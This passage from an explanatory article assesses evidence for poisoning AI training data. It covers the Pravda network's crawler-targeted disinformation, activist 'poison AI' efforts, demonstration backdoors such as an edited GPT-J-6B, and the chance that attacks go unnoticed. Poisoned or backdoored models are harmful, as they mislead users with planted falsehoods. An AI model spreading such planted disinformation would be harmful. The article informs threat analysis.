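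The other case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 Russian websites that has published millions of articles apparently designed for AI developers' web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles entered training data and changed any model's behavior. In one preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the network's disinformation. The chatbots referred to its sites almost entirely on narrow topics with few reliable sources, which suggests that they found the articles through web search. The operators evidently paid for a lot of text but gained little influence over training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that some activists also hope to ruin models by corrupting their data, but this doesn't show that they have had any effect.

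Most documented cases of altered models are demonstrations, such as Mithril Security's edited GPT-J-6B. As of July 2026, Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. The bit-flip results described earlier also come from researchers' own tests.

The lack of confirmed attacks could mean that they cost more than the published prices suggest, or that cheaper methods, such as stealing passwords, make them unnecessary. Successful attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Banerjee compares such attacks with government sabotage such as Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Victims of such operations rarely want publicity, and the attackers have no reason to announce them.
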